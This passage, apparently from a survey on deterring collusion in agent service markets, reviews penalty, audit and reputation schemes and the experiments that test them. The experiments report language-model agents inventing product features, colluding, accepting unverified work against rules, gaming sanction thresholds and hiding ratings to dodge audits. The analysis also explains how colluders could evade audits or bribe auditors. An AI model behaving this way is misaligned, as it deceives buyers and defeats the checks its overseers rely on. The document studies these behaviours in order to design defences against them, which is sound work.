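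Let e be the highest probability that the program misjudges a rating, whether the rating is true or false. If one finding is enough for the blacklist, a cheating seller ends up there with a probability of at least 1 − e, and an honest one with a probability of at most e. Cheating therefore raises the risk by at least 1 − 2e. Let n be the number of transactions the seller has left, u its honest profit on each, and v its extra gain from cheating once. Vu and Aberer's condition for honesty is

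n × u × (1 − 2e) ≥ v

With a profit of 1, a gain of 2 and an error rate of 30%, the seller stays honest in all but its last five transactions. As long as the error rate is below 50%, a seller with enough future transactions will stay honest. Vu and Aberer conclude that any trust model more accurate than a coin toss can keep long-lived sellers honest, even if sellers manipulate ratings.

This conclusion is too strong for inaccurate trust models. The proof treats all future transactions as certain income, although an honest seller can be blacklisted by mistake after any of them. At the 30% error limit, an honest seller lasts only about three transactions on average. A seller that takes this into account has less future income to lose. Even with an unlimited future and no discounting, the condition becomes (1 − 2e) / e ≥ v / u, so if the gain v is twice the honest profit u, the error rate e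 must be at most 25%.

Requiring several independent findings solves this problem, because mistakes rarely coincide. With an error rate of 40% and three findings required, a cheating seller has a 21.6% chance of being blacklisted after a transaction, and an honest seller has a 6.4% chance. Because this also makes cheating less risky, it keeps sellers honest only if they expect to stay in the market long enough. For short-lived sellers and a high number of required findings, Vu and Aberer recommend error rates below 5%.

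They also show that buyers can save money by running an accurate but expensive trust model only occasionally and trusting all ratings the rest of the time. If cheating gains a seller as much as an honest transaction does and the error rate is 35%, buyers need to run the expensive model 33% of the time for a seller with ten transactions left, and about 7% of the time for one with fifty left.

In Vu and Aberer's simulations, cooperation was high when sellers completed about fifty transactions on average. When most sellers completed fewer than ten, the trust model had too little history to learn from, its error rate rose above 50%, and cooperation fell sharply.

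### CARP, a penalty based on complaints

Audits cost money, so a market may want to rely on customer complaints instead. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a formula for this called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty). It is designed for language-model merchants that invent product features in their listings, such as a merchant that calls a jacket waterproof because its rivals do. CARP targets lies by single merchants, not collusion, but both uses raise the same problems of how severe to make penalties, how to let merchants recover their reputation, and how to handle mistaken penalties.

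A platform that uses CARP cannot see which claims are false. It sees only the complaint rate D, which mixes complaints from misled buyers with mistaken complaints from satisfied ones:

D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + random noise

H is the harm a merchant does. It increases with the share of the merchant's added claims that are invented and with the number of buyers the merchant reaches. p_det is the probability that a misled buyer complains, and p_false is the probability that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake.

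Each merchant has a reputation R between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating of up to five stars. A better rating brings more sales. After each round, the reputation regains a fixed share ρ of what it lacks and loses the penalty P:

new R = R + ρ × (1 − R) − P

P = c × (1 + λ × R) × max(0, D − τ)

The term τ is the rate of complaints a merchant can receive without penalty. Above that rate, the penalty grows with each complaint. It grows faster for merchants with a high reputation because buyers trust them and question their claims less, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints.

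The platform sets τ slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints. It estimates this rate from the merchants with the fewest complaints, which works only if honest or nearly honest merchants are common enough. The slope λ should be one less than the ratio of the complaint probability at the lowest reputation to that at the highest. The platform cannot measure this ratio without knowing which buyers were misled, so Yang and colleagues assume a value. The platform then chooses c, the overall strength.

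In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A merchant with a 6% complaint rate therefore received no penalty. A complaint rate of 17.5% exceeded τ by 0.1, so a merchant with a perfect reputation lost 0.46 × c and one with a reputation of 0.5 lost 0.28 × c. Random audits would not need a penalty that rises with reputation, because their chance of exposing a lie does not depend on how much buyers trust the merchant.

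Yang and colleagues tested CARP in simulated markets built from real catalogs, with thirty merchants in each. Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all much weaker than current frontier models, played the merchants. Telling them to be honest had little effect, and under competitive pressure they still invented features at rates of 63% to 80%.

To compare penalties, the researchers added the share of buyers misled by false claims to the share of sales that honest merchants lost to mistaken complaints. CARP gave the lowest total for all four models. Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, but only 89% without the tolerance band, 91% under a constant penalty, and 96% under each of three older formulas. One of these older formulas averages a merchant's whole history, so a long clean record dilutes recent complaints.

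All these comparisons included SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction), a short note that a program adds to the merchant's prompt after a round in which the merchant's reputation fell. The note says that the last change to the listing is hurting the merchant and tells it to reverse the change. It does not mention honesty or point to a particular claim. In a second version, the note stays in the prompt for the rest of the run, because merchants otherwise started inventing features again once their score recovered.

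A separate experiment tested whether the penalty or the note changed the merchants' behavior. Some merchants received neither. Others received a neutral note about reviewing their work, with or without the penalty, whenever SPARC would have appeared. A last group received both CARP and SPARC. The neutral note had almost no effect, and adding the penalty to it changed little. With the penalty and the lasting SPARC note, the rate of invention fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, by 17 points in GPT-4.1-mini and by 34 points in Gemini-2.5-Flash.

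Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, since merchants lied when lying carried no penalty and stopped when it lost them sales. The evidence for that is mixed. Merchants that lost sales but did not get the SPARC note hardly changed, so the loss alone did not deter them. The note also supplies part of the reasoning, since it includes the cause of the loss and what to do about it. When the researchers showed such a note in every round, merchants became honest even without a penalty. However, when the prompt simply explained that false claims lower reputation and sales, the rate of invention stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% under SPARC. In an open market, only a merchant's owner could add the note, and an owner that profits from lies has little reason to do so unless the penalty is large enough.

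A tolerance band gives merchants a reason to lie just enough to stay inside it. When the researchers told the models to try this, the models lied too much, inventing 47% to 77% of the features they added. They lost reputation but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A merchant that calculated perfectly would escape the penalty but could mislead only about 2% of buyers. That figure rises to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common, and the penalty stops working when complaints about lies are no more frequent than mistaken ones.

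Collusion would often leave CARP without a usable signal, because colluders do not complain about each other and overcharged customers may never notice. False complaints could also push an honest rival's complaint rate above the tolerance band. Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work. Audit findings could replace complaints in the formula, but the formula would still lower one merchant's score at a time, even if several had shared the gain.

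## Deterring a group rather than a single agent

A penalty that deters one agent may not deter a group, because the members can share the risk as well as the gain. Suppose a broker steers a job to a translator, the translator does it badly, and a reviewer approves the result. Together they earn 6 more than they would from honest work, or 2 each. As before, the chance of being caught is 0.08 and each member has 49 to lose.

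If an audit exposes only the translator, the translator's expected loss is 0.08 × 49 = 3.92. This is more than its share of 2, so it would refuse to collude for that share alone. But the broker and the reviewer risk nothing and earn 2 each. If each gives the translator 1, the translator earns 4, which covers its expected loss, and the other two still gain 1 each.

### The coalition condition

To see when a group can make such a deal, let G be its joint gain from one collusive transaction, and let L₁, L₂ and so on be the losses of the members that an exposure punishes. Each of these members needs a share of at least q times its own loss, and the shares add up to G. If G is larger than all the expected losses together, the group can divide it so that everyone comes out ahead. If G is smaller, no division can do that. Collusion therefore does not pay for the group if

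q × (L₁ + L₂ + …) ≥ G

In the example, the result depends on how many members an exposure punishes.

| Members punished | Total loss | Expected loss (q × total loss) | Deters a joint gain of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the audited one | 49 | 3.92 | No |
| Two | 98 | 7.84 | Yes |
| All three | 147 | 11.76 | Yes |

More frequent audits can make up for punishing fewer members. Auditing 5.1% of jobs is enough if all three members lose their reputations, but the auditor has to check 15.3% if only one does. The group can also arrange its work so that an audit would expose the member with the least to lose. If the translator is new and has only 5 to lose, the group loses an average of 0.4 per job when the translator is the only member audits can expose.

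The condition assumes that colluders can pay one another. If they cannot, each member joins only if its own share is worth its own risk, so the single-agent deterrence condition applies to each member separately. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, considered payments between colluders hard to arrange because such small transfers were difficult and expensive. That obstacle is weaker in a market where agents already pay each other a cent at a time. Colluders still have to trust each other, since no court will enforce their agreement.

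### Punishing the partners

An audit of the bad translation identifies the translator, but the auditor still has to find out who else took part. The auditor doesn't have to succeed every time. In the example, a 27% chance of tracing each partner is enough to deter the group. Payment records and referral logs may show the connection, but checks on each agent separately can miss it. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that coordination among bidding agents can leave each agent's own record looking normal and appear only in the joint pattern, and that honest pairs can look correlated too.

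Punishing partners on weak evidence harms honest agents that worked with a cheat. Suppose an honest broker sends all its jobs to a translator that secretly cheats on 5% of them. If audits catch 8% of the cheating, they expose the translator on 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of jobs. If an exposure also permanently excludes the broker, the present value of the broker's business falls from 50 to about 42.

A lighter penalty for partners reduces this harm. If the audited agent loses 49, each of the other two needs to lose only 13 to deter the group, because 0.08 × (49 + 13 + 13) = 6. A suspension of 16 periods achieves this. The honest broker would then lose about 5% of its profit.

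The threat of punishment also gives partners a reason to be careful about whom they work with. Moazin (2010), in *Incentive-based Reputation of Web Services Communities*, attaches reputation to a whole community of services that do the same job. A master service leads each community and controls its membership. A separate controller audits the record of customer ratings and penalises communities that fake them. The penalty hurts every member, including those that had no part in the fraud, but the master can expel a member that endangers the rest.

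In an open market, a broker can protect itself in a similar way by dropping a translator it suspects of cheating. But it may also avoid new translators because it knows nothing about them. And if it discovers that its translator has been cheating, it has a reason to keep quiet, since exposure would cost it money too. A market that punishes partners should therefore exempt those that report the cheating.

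### A controller that inspects ratings

The models closest to this market come from research on web services, programs that other programs call over the internet. *On the Reputation of Agent-Based Web Services* (Khosravifar, Bentahar and colleagues, 2010) considers services that collude with customers to get fake positive ratings. A service might promise a customer lower prices in return, or invent customers. A controller agent monitors the ratings and can lower a service's reputation.

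The controller in this model chooses which services to investigate based on changes in their reputation, rather than at random. It compares a service's reputation with what it would be without the latest ratings, and starts a secret investigation if the difference exceeds a set proportion. It then decides whether to penalise the service or ignore the change.

Imp is the improvement in reputation from fake ratings, Pn is the penalty, and ω is their sum. The controller gains π for a correct decision and loses π for a wrong one.

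| | Controller penalises | Controller ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Service fakes ratings | service gets −ω, controller gets π | service gets ω, controller gets −π |
| Service is honest | service gets −ω, controller gets −π | service gets 0, controller gets π |

A successful faker gains Imp + Pn rather than Imp, because its gain in the model is the difference between the reputation it has and the one it deserves, which would include the penalty.

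If the game lasts one round, the only equilibrium is that the service fakes ratings and the controller penalises it. The service gains by faking if it expects the controller to ignore it, and gains nothing by being honest if it expects a penalty, because the penalty harms honest and faking services equally. The inspection game in the section on audits had a different result because an audit there never harmed an honest agent.

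Khosravifar and colleagues then repeat the game over several periods. In the two-period version, the service chooses in each period whether to fake, and the controller can penalise, ignore or stop investigating. If the service does not know how the controller acted before, repetition alone does not change the outcome. The service still fakes in every period, and the controller still penalises it.

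The outcome changes if the service knows the penalty and how accurate the controller is. Let q be the probability that the controller recognises a fake. The service then gains Imp with probability 1 − q and loses Pn with probability q, so honesty is the better choice if

Pn ≥ (1 − q) / q × Imp

and the controller needs an accuracy of at least

q ≥ Imp / (Imp + Pn)

(The paper prints this bound as 1 / (Imp + Pn), which is correct only if Imp equals 1.) When the condition holds, honest services and a controller that leaves them alone form an equilibrium, and neither side could do better without making the other worse off.

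The controller must catch at least half of all fakes if the penalty equals the improvement gained by faking, and at least one in ten if the penalty is nine times as large. This requirement is easier to meet than the deterrence condition q × L ≥ g, because the controller removes the fake ratings it finds, so a caught faker does not keep its gain. But the penalty is a loss of reputation points, and a service cannot lose more points than it has. A service that has a score of 0.6 and can raise it to 0.7 with fake ratings can lose at most 0.6, so the controller must catch at least one fake in seven.

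In the simulation, fewer than 10% of the services that considered past penalties were still faking ratings after 175 runs. Services that ignored past penalties behaved erratically, and the controller's accuracy improved less. This difference is expected because the researchers programmed the first group to respond to penalties.

The model punishes only the service and not the customers who wrote the fake ratings, so the coalition condition has just one loss on its left-hand side. Khosravifar, Bentahar and colleagues (2011), in *Collusion-Resistant Reputation Mechanism for Multi-Agents Systems*, include providers, consumers and a controller in one game and look for conditions that make truthfulness a dominant strategy, meaning each player's best choice whatever the others do. Even then, a group that can share its gains may still collude, because its other members can compensate one that loses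 by cheating.

### Trusted reports

The 2010 model takes the controller's accuracy as given. Jurca and Faltings, in *Reputation-based Service Level Agreements for Web Services*, show how a market could instead collect ratings from clients and use a few independent checks to keep the ratings honest. In their setting, a provider promises a level of quality to a group of clients and owes every client a refund if the group's reports show that the service fell short. Clients therefore have a reason to complain even when the service was good.

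To counter this, the market pays clients for their reports according to how well they match somebody else's report on the same provider. This works because a client's own experience affects what it expects others to report. In later work, Jurca and Faltings give the example of a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones 15%, and a customer, Alice, initially thinks there is an 80% chance that her plumber is good. She puts the probability that another customer will be satisfied at 87% after a good job and 39% after a bad one.

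Suppose the market pays $1.54 for a positive report that matches another customer's report, $2.62 for a negative report that matches, and nothing for a report that does not match. If the other customer is honest, Alice can expect the following payments.

| Alice's experience | Payment if she reports "good" | Payment if she reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good job | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad job | $0.60 | $1.60 |

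Honesty earns a customer $1 more in either case, so the payments deter a single liar. But they reward customers who lie as a group. If all customers agree to report "bad" every time, their reports always match and each earns $2.62, compared with an average of about $1.40 for honesty.

Reports from trusted testers remove this reward. The market hires testers to use the service anonymously and compares each client's report with one tester's report, chosen at random from a small set. Colluders no longer gain by agreeing with each other. A client that had a good job and reports a bad one now gives up $1, whatever the other colluders do. If the market sets the payments high enough that this loss exceeds the refund from a false complaint, every member does better by leaving the group and telling the truth.

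Jurca and Faltings conclude that no such coalition of clients is stable, but their proof covers only groups that do not share gains. Suppose each false complaint saves every client one cent and costs the client who files it two cents in lost payments. A client acting alone would not lie. But in a group of ten, each lie saves the members ten cents in total and costs them two, so a group that shares its gains will lie. To deter it, the lost payment would have to exceed ten cents. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge this weakness for a client that controls several identities, and rely on security measures that tie accounts to real people to address it.

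The method's main attraction is its low cost. In *Reliable and Inexpensive QoS Monitoring in Service Markets*, Jurca, Binder and Faltings report that payments to clients can be as low as 1% of the price of the service. In their example, a service delivers closing stock prices to 681 clients. Measuring quality as accurately with testers alone would take about 75 test purchases, or 11% of all requests, and would cost about four times as much. They also find that honest reporting is quite stable once established, because a large share of clients, such as 20%, must lie before lying becomes worthwhile for the others. The market could then stop buying tests until a change is detected.

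These savings depend on the provider treating all clients alike. A tester's purchase, like a planted job, shows only how the provider treats strangers. Trusted reports therefore counter false ratings but not the other forms of collusion, such as steering jobs to a partner.

### Which groups of raters can payments deter?

Jurca and Faltings's *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* examines how well payments can deter collusion among raters when the market cannot tell which reports to trust. This depends on how many raters collude, whether they can coordinate to tell different lies, and whether they can share their earnings.

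| Colluding raters | Can they share earnings? | Can payments deter them? |
|---|---|---|
| All, using the same strategy | No | Yes, with at least four reports |
| All, using different strategies | No | In part: some lying equilibria remain, but honesty can pay better |
| Some of them | No | Yes, and honesty can be a dominant strategy if at most half collude |
| Some of them, run by one controller | Yes | Yes, even with only one honest report left, but often at a very high cost |
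| All, run by one controller | Yes | No |

A market can deter colluding raters that all use the same strategy by not rewarding unanimity. Even a good service occasionally fails, so real customers rarely all agree. The market therefore pays most for a report that matches all but one of the others, and colluders that always send identical reports never receive the highest payment.

A group of raters can imitate this natural disagreement if it can assign different lies to different members. Payments can still make such plans less profitable than honesty, but only if the raters agree on their plan before they use the service. If they compare experiences first, no payment scheme can make honesty strictly better, because a rater that knows what the others will report can choose whichever report pays more, regardless of its own experience.

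When some raters are honest, the cost of deterring collusion depends on what fraction of the raters collude. Jurca and Faltings simulated 5,000 random problems and found that resisting colluders who do not share earnings costs almost nothing as long as fewer than a third of the raters collude. Above a third, the cost rises exponentially. If one controller runs several raters, the payments have to make its total earnings highest when all of its raters tell the truth. The cost of doing this begins to rise steeply when the controller runs about half of the raters.

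The last case in the table is impossible because a controller that holds every identity writes all the reports. Whatever formula the market uses to turn reports into payments, the controller can work out which reports pay most and submit them, regardless of what happened. An audit can help because it adds a result that the controller did not write.

The positive results also require demanding assumptions. The market has to know how often good and bad providers satisfy their customers and design the payments for a particular number of colluders. The payments must also grow in proportion to what a rater could earn by lying. A translator that gains a year of extra business from a false rating could easily offer the rater more than the market pays.

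### Rewards for reporting the group

A market can also pay members of the group to report collusion. In the running example, each of the three members earns 2 from a collusive job, so a member does better to report it if the reward is more than 2 and the member faces no penalty. The group could offer that member a larger share to stay silent, but the other two could also claim the reward, and keeping all three silent would cost more than the joint gain of 6. If the group expects to collude ten more times, staying silent is worth about 20 to each member, and the reward has to be larger than that.

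*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a scheme of this kind for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. A member of a colluding group can report the group anonymously before it acts, but must put up a second deposit to do so. A system manager watches whether the accused agents behave as the report predicts. If they do, they lose their honesty deposits and the reporter receives the money. If they do not, the reporter loses its second deposit, which discourages false accusations. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and reports that arrive after the damage earn nothing, so agents cannot profit from the collusion first and then from reporting it.

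In a group of n agents with an honesty deposit of D each, the reward for reporting collusion is (n − 1) × D. Reporting is more profitable than colluding if this reward exceeds a member's profit from collusion. A pair is the hardest group to deter, because the reporter receives only one deposit. If two agents could take over all the work in the system, each deposit would have to be worth half of the total profit.

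#### Can the reporter stay anonymous?

Anonymity matters for an agent that reports collusion because colluders can demand deposits from each other and confiscate a traitor's. Liu and colleagues use ring signatures, which prove that one member of a list signed a message without revealing which one. The reporter loses its honesty deposit along with the others, then gets it back in secret as part of the reward. Liu and colleagues put the chance of guessing the reporter at 10% when the list has ten agents.

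That figure is too low for the agents the reporter has most reason to fear. If only three agents knew about the plan, each of the two that did not report it knows that the reporter is one of the other two. If only two knew, the one that did not report it knows immediately that the other did. A group could also agree to destroy all its members' internal deposits after any report, which would punish the reporter without identifying it.

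#### What the experiments found

The simulations have ten agents that choose among tasks worth 100 each. In some runs, two to five of them collude by keeping tasks to themselves or by physically blocking others. When a pair blocked the others, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.5% to 62.3%. With a valid report, it returned to 70.5%. The researchers built the reporter into these runs, so the runs don't show whether an agent would choose to report.

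In a separate test of how often models colluded at different deposits, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 always colluded when there was no deposit. At the least random setting, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the most random setting, deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 were needed to bring collusion close to zero for all three. Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000 and say that this agrees with their theory. But for the worst case, the theory requires half of the total, which is about 50,000 for 1,000 tasks worth 100 each if the work costs the agents little. The deposits that worked were far below that level.

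The researchers also removed parts of the scheme one at a time.

| Part removed | Change in the collusion rate |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | DeepSeek rose from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000 |
| Reward for reporting | ChatGPT rose from 53% to 67% at a deposit of 500 |
| Honesty deposit | All three models colluded 100% of the time |

Without the reward, DeepSeek also colluded more again at deposits above 3,000, reaching 53% at 4,000. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that penalties alone cannot reliably deter collusion. A calculating agent would not collude more as the penalty rises, so the result may reflect how this model responds to the prompt. The effect of the deposit is also hard to separate from that of the reward, because forfeited deposits pay for the rewards.

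Finally, the researchers gave language models control of two robot arms and a small robot car. The arms competed to collect two red blocks. Without the scheme, the left arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the right arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. With the scheme, the agents said they would not collude, and several said they were ready to report others.

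This demonstration shows that models controlling physical machines can propose such deals, but not how often they do, because the paper gives no number of runs or collusion rates for it. Declarations of honesty are also weak evidence when agents know that others may report them. The robots had no reputation or future business to lose, so the experiment cannot show how rewards for reporting would combine with a reputation penalty.

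Rewards for reporting do not deter a controller that runs the whole group. If one of its agents reports the others, the controller receives a reward funded by its own deposits.

### When the auditor joins the group

All these schemes need someone honest to judge the evidence. Khosravifar and colleagues assume an honest controller, and Liu and colleagues assume an honest manager because a dishonest one could damage the system without any help from the agents. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a program on a blockchain holds the money, but the manager still decides whether a report is valid. In a decentralised market, the auditors are agents too, so others can bribe them.

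If providers can choose their own auditors, they need only one corrupt auditor to reduce their chance of being caught to zero. Random assignment limits the damage. If the three colluders have bribed one auditor in ten, the chance of being caught falls from 0.08 to 0.072, and the group's expected loss falls from 11.76 to about 10.6, still well above its gain of 6. If exposure punishes all three, the group would have to control 49% of the auditors before collusion became profitable.

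Random assignment is less useful if the colluders can identify their auditor after it is assigned and offer it a bribe. An auditor that has discovered the scheme can save the group a loss of 147 by staying silent, so the group can afford to pay it almost that much. Keeping the auditor's identity secret makes bribery harder, and the testers that Jurca and Faltings propose already work anonymously. But an auditor that wants a bribe can still contact the group.

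Second audits make such bribes riskier. An auditor that accepts a bribe has in effect become another member of the coalition, so the coalition condition applies to the cover-up as well. Let s be the chance that a second audit exposes the cover-up, and A what the auditor would lose. The joint gain is the 147 that the group avoids losing, and the total at risk is 147 + A. A bribe therefore does not pay if

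s × (147 + A) ≥ 147

If the market rechecks a quarter of all audits and a second audit exposes a cover-up 80% of the time, then s = 0.2 and the auditor must have at least 588 to lose, twelve times as much as one provider has. If the market rechecks every audit, the auditor needs only about 37 to lose, but there are twice as many checks as with no rechecking. Punishing the whole group also gives it more reason to bribe the auditor. If the group lost only 49 when exposed, an auditor with 196 to lose would be safe from bribery at s = 0.2.

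Second audits work only if the market picks the second auditor independently and hides the first verdict from it. Otherwise, a lazy auditor could copy the verdict, and a corrupt one could coordinate with the first auditor. Second audits can also protect honest providers from extortion. A provider with 49 to lose might pay a dishonest auditor to withhold an invented finding, unless it can demand a second audit and recover the fee if the finding is false.

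## How language-model agents respond to audits, penalties and reputation

The deterrence condition assumes that an agent compares its gain from collusion with its expected loss, and stops colluding when the loss is larger. Language models may not do this. A model might overlook a penalty, fail to connect it with its own behavior, or continue an established pattern of collusion after the gain has disappeared. Several experiments test how models respond to enforcement, audit rules or reputation, but each covers only part of the remedy.

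### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* compares three ways of governing a market in which two firms tend to divide two products between them. Under the first, nothing restrains the firms. Under the second, each firm's prompt bans collusion, but nobody enforces the ban. Under the third, a program checks the published quantities and market shares every round and applies a fixed scale of sanctions, from a warning, through fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the firm's profit for the round, to suspension for several rounds. A firm that competes again can earn credits that reduce its fine. Each round, both firms also receive a notice with their status and advice on how to recover.

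GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms. Each model played against a copy of itself and against the other two. The researchers ran each of these six pairings 15 times under each form of governance, for 90 runs per form. They graded every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing market concentration and each firm's specialisation with what they would be if the firms competed.

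| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban made little difference on average, but the mean grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The sanctions lowered the grade in all six pairings.

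The specialisation figures behind the grades can be converted into shares of output. With the costs and demand in Lin and colleagues' original version of this market, a competing firm would put about 64% of its output into the product it makes more cheaply. The reported averages imply that the more specialised firm in each run put about 82% of its output into one product without governance, 81% under the ban and 67% under sanctions.

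These results fit the deterrence condition, which the paper states in nearly the same form. However, the program enforced the rules much more strongly than an audit of one job in ten would, because it checked every round and its highest fine took the whole round's profit. Even so, the threat alone rarely deterred the firms. The program acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, and in those runs the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Across all 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from firms that changed their behavior after a sanction.

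The program also fined firms for high concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two measures to grade collusion. A firm could therefore earn a good grade by learning where the limits were. For example, one condition for relief from sanctions is that the squared market shares add up to at most 0.65, and a firm with 77% of a product's sales can meet it. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that the firms did more than stay within the limits, but part of that fall came from the fines themselves. The paper lists such gaming of thresholds as an open problem.

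### Stopping collusion that has already formed

*Sticky Collusion* starts with agents that already collude. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, then decide whether to accept the other's check. The rules require an agent to see its partner's complete log before accepting, but the logs run to thousands of characters and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. However, a correct verdict earns 10 points, and the partner's work is usually good, so an agent that accepts without the log usually earns the points. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

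The experiment used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with 15 pairs of agents per model. Once a pair had colluded twice, the researcher saved its history and resumed it under different conditions, so the same pair could be compared across conditions. There were 1,325 runs in total. The table shows what share of the three to five episodes after each change were collusive.

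| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
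| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is hard to reconcile with the deterrence condition. Once the reward stops, the gain from collusion is zero, so an agent that compares gains and losses has no reason to break the rule. Yet one DeepSeek agent wrote in its private reasoning, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept," although the protocol forbade accepting. Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of ten episodes. The reward was therefore necessary to start the collusion but not to keep it going.

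#### The penalty and the message

The unexplained penalty had no reliable effect on any of the three models, which may be partly due to its size. A penalty of 10 only cancels the 10 points an agent earns by correctly accepting good work, and rejecting good work earns nothing. An agent that is sure its partner's work is good therefore gets the same score whether it accepts or rejects it. In the deterrence condition, this means q × L only equals g.

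The audit message named the violation but left the payoffs unchanged. With the message, collusion fell in all 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs, 6 of the 15 DeepSeek pairs and 3 of the 15 Gemini pairs. For GPT-6-Luna at least, knowing the reason for the penalty mattered more than losing points. The message might have worked without the penalty, but the experiment did not test this.

#### Replacing a partner

When the reward stopped and a fresh agent replaced one of the colluders, the newcomer always followed the rule, so the pair could no longer collude. The remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. With their old partners, the rates for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini had been 88% and 100%, so a partner that followed the rule had some influence on them.

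If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Between two fresh agents, it formed in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, with or without an experienced colluder. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. The same might happen in a market that excludes one colluder but leaves its partner in place, which is another reason to penalise partners as well.

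#### Memory and the impossible rule

Erasing both agents' entire memory ended the collusion, but erasing part of it usually did not. In each of the three models, the researcher removed the past messages, the private reflections or the reasons given for verdicts, one at a time, and collusion continued in eight of the nine cases. If a controller restarts an exposed agent under a new name but lets it keep its memory, the habit of colluding may also remain.

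The most reliable remedy, which involved no penalty, was to lift the message limit so that agents could send complete logs. The colluders had broken the rule because the limit made it impossible to follow. After the researcher lifted the limit and planted faulty work, they accepted that work in only 2 of 135 cases.

This also limits how far the experiment applies to a service market. Accepting a good summary when the full log cannot arrive is a reasonable response to a bad rule, and it is less harmful than approving work that both agents know to be poor. The experiment included only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, so its rates may be too high for agents that are slower to collude.

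### When agents have to work out the consequences

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer their best response from a description of an audit rule. The setting has no collusion. A model answers a question, then rates how much each part of the question influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. A verifier checks some of these ratings. For each one, it changes the corresponding part of the question three times and measures how often the answer changes. The model loses the square of the difference between its rating and that measured frequency.

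The verifier cannot check everything. If it concentrates on the parts that the model rates as important, the model can avoid checks by rating everything at zero. Suppose that changing one part of the question changes the answer half of the time. The honest rating is 0.5, but three trials can never come out at exactly half, so an honest model loses 0.083 on average per check. A rating of zero avoids the check and so loses nothing. If the verifier instead picks parts at random, the model's ratings don't affect what is checked. A rating of zero then loses 0.333 on average per check, so the model does better by rating honestly.

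Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that calculates its best response perfectly. It falsely reported that 37% of the parts had no influence when checks followed the ratings, but it was always honest when checks were random. Choosing 10% of the checks at random was enough to make about 98% of its ratings honest.

The required share of random checks depends on how noisy the checks are. If every part changes the answer half the time, the paper's formula requires more than 25% of the checks to be random for honesty to beat hiding everything. Targeted audits in a service market need a random component for a similar reason.

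The researchers then gave the same choice to five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 200 questions from each of four standard test sets. The menu included an honest report, one with every rating at zero, and one with every rating high. When the menu showed the expected reward for each option, the models almost always hid everything if checks followed the ratings and reported honestly if checks were random. When they saw only a description of the audit rule, they chose the honest report much less often.

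Results from the first version are weak evidence that models reason strategically, because the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown. The second version is closer to a real market, where nobody tells an agent the expected value of colluding.

Models can also learn from experience. When they played repeatedly and saw their running score, their reports shifted in the predicted direction, most clearly for Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro over twenty rounds. This learning may make rare audits less effective, however, because a colluder would usually learn that collusion is profitable before it is first exposed.

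### Reputation in a market of scripted cheats

The experiments so far punish agents by taking away points or money. *Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead used reputation in a simulated service market with 100 agents running on GPT-5 Nano. Over 100 rounds, requesters chose the provider they trusted most, based on their own experience and reports from others, and offered more money to providers above a trust threshold. A provider could do good work, do cheap and poor work, commit fraud, or refuse the job. There were no audits, so trust depended on how requesters judged the responses they received.

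The researchers compared Ev-Trust with three older systems, including EigenTrust, which combines all the ratings of an agent into one score and gives more weight to trusted raters.

| | Ev-Trust | EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds an honest provider stayed active | 95.8 | 77.0 |
| Rounds a fraudulent provider stayed active | 33.7 | 37.4 |
| Interactions with fraudulent providers | 9.5% | 12.9% |
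| Interactions with providers of cheap, poor work | 14.2% | 10.1% |
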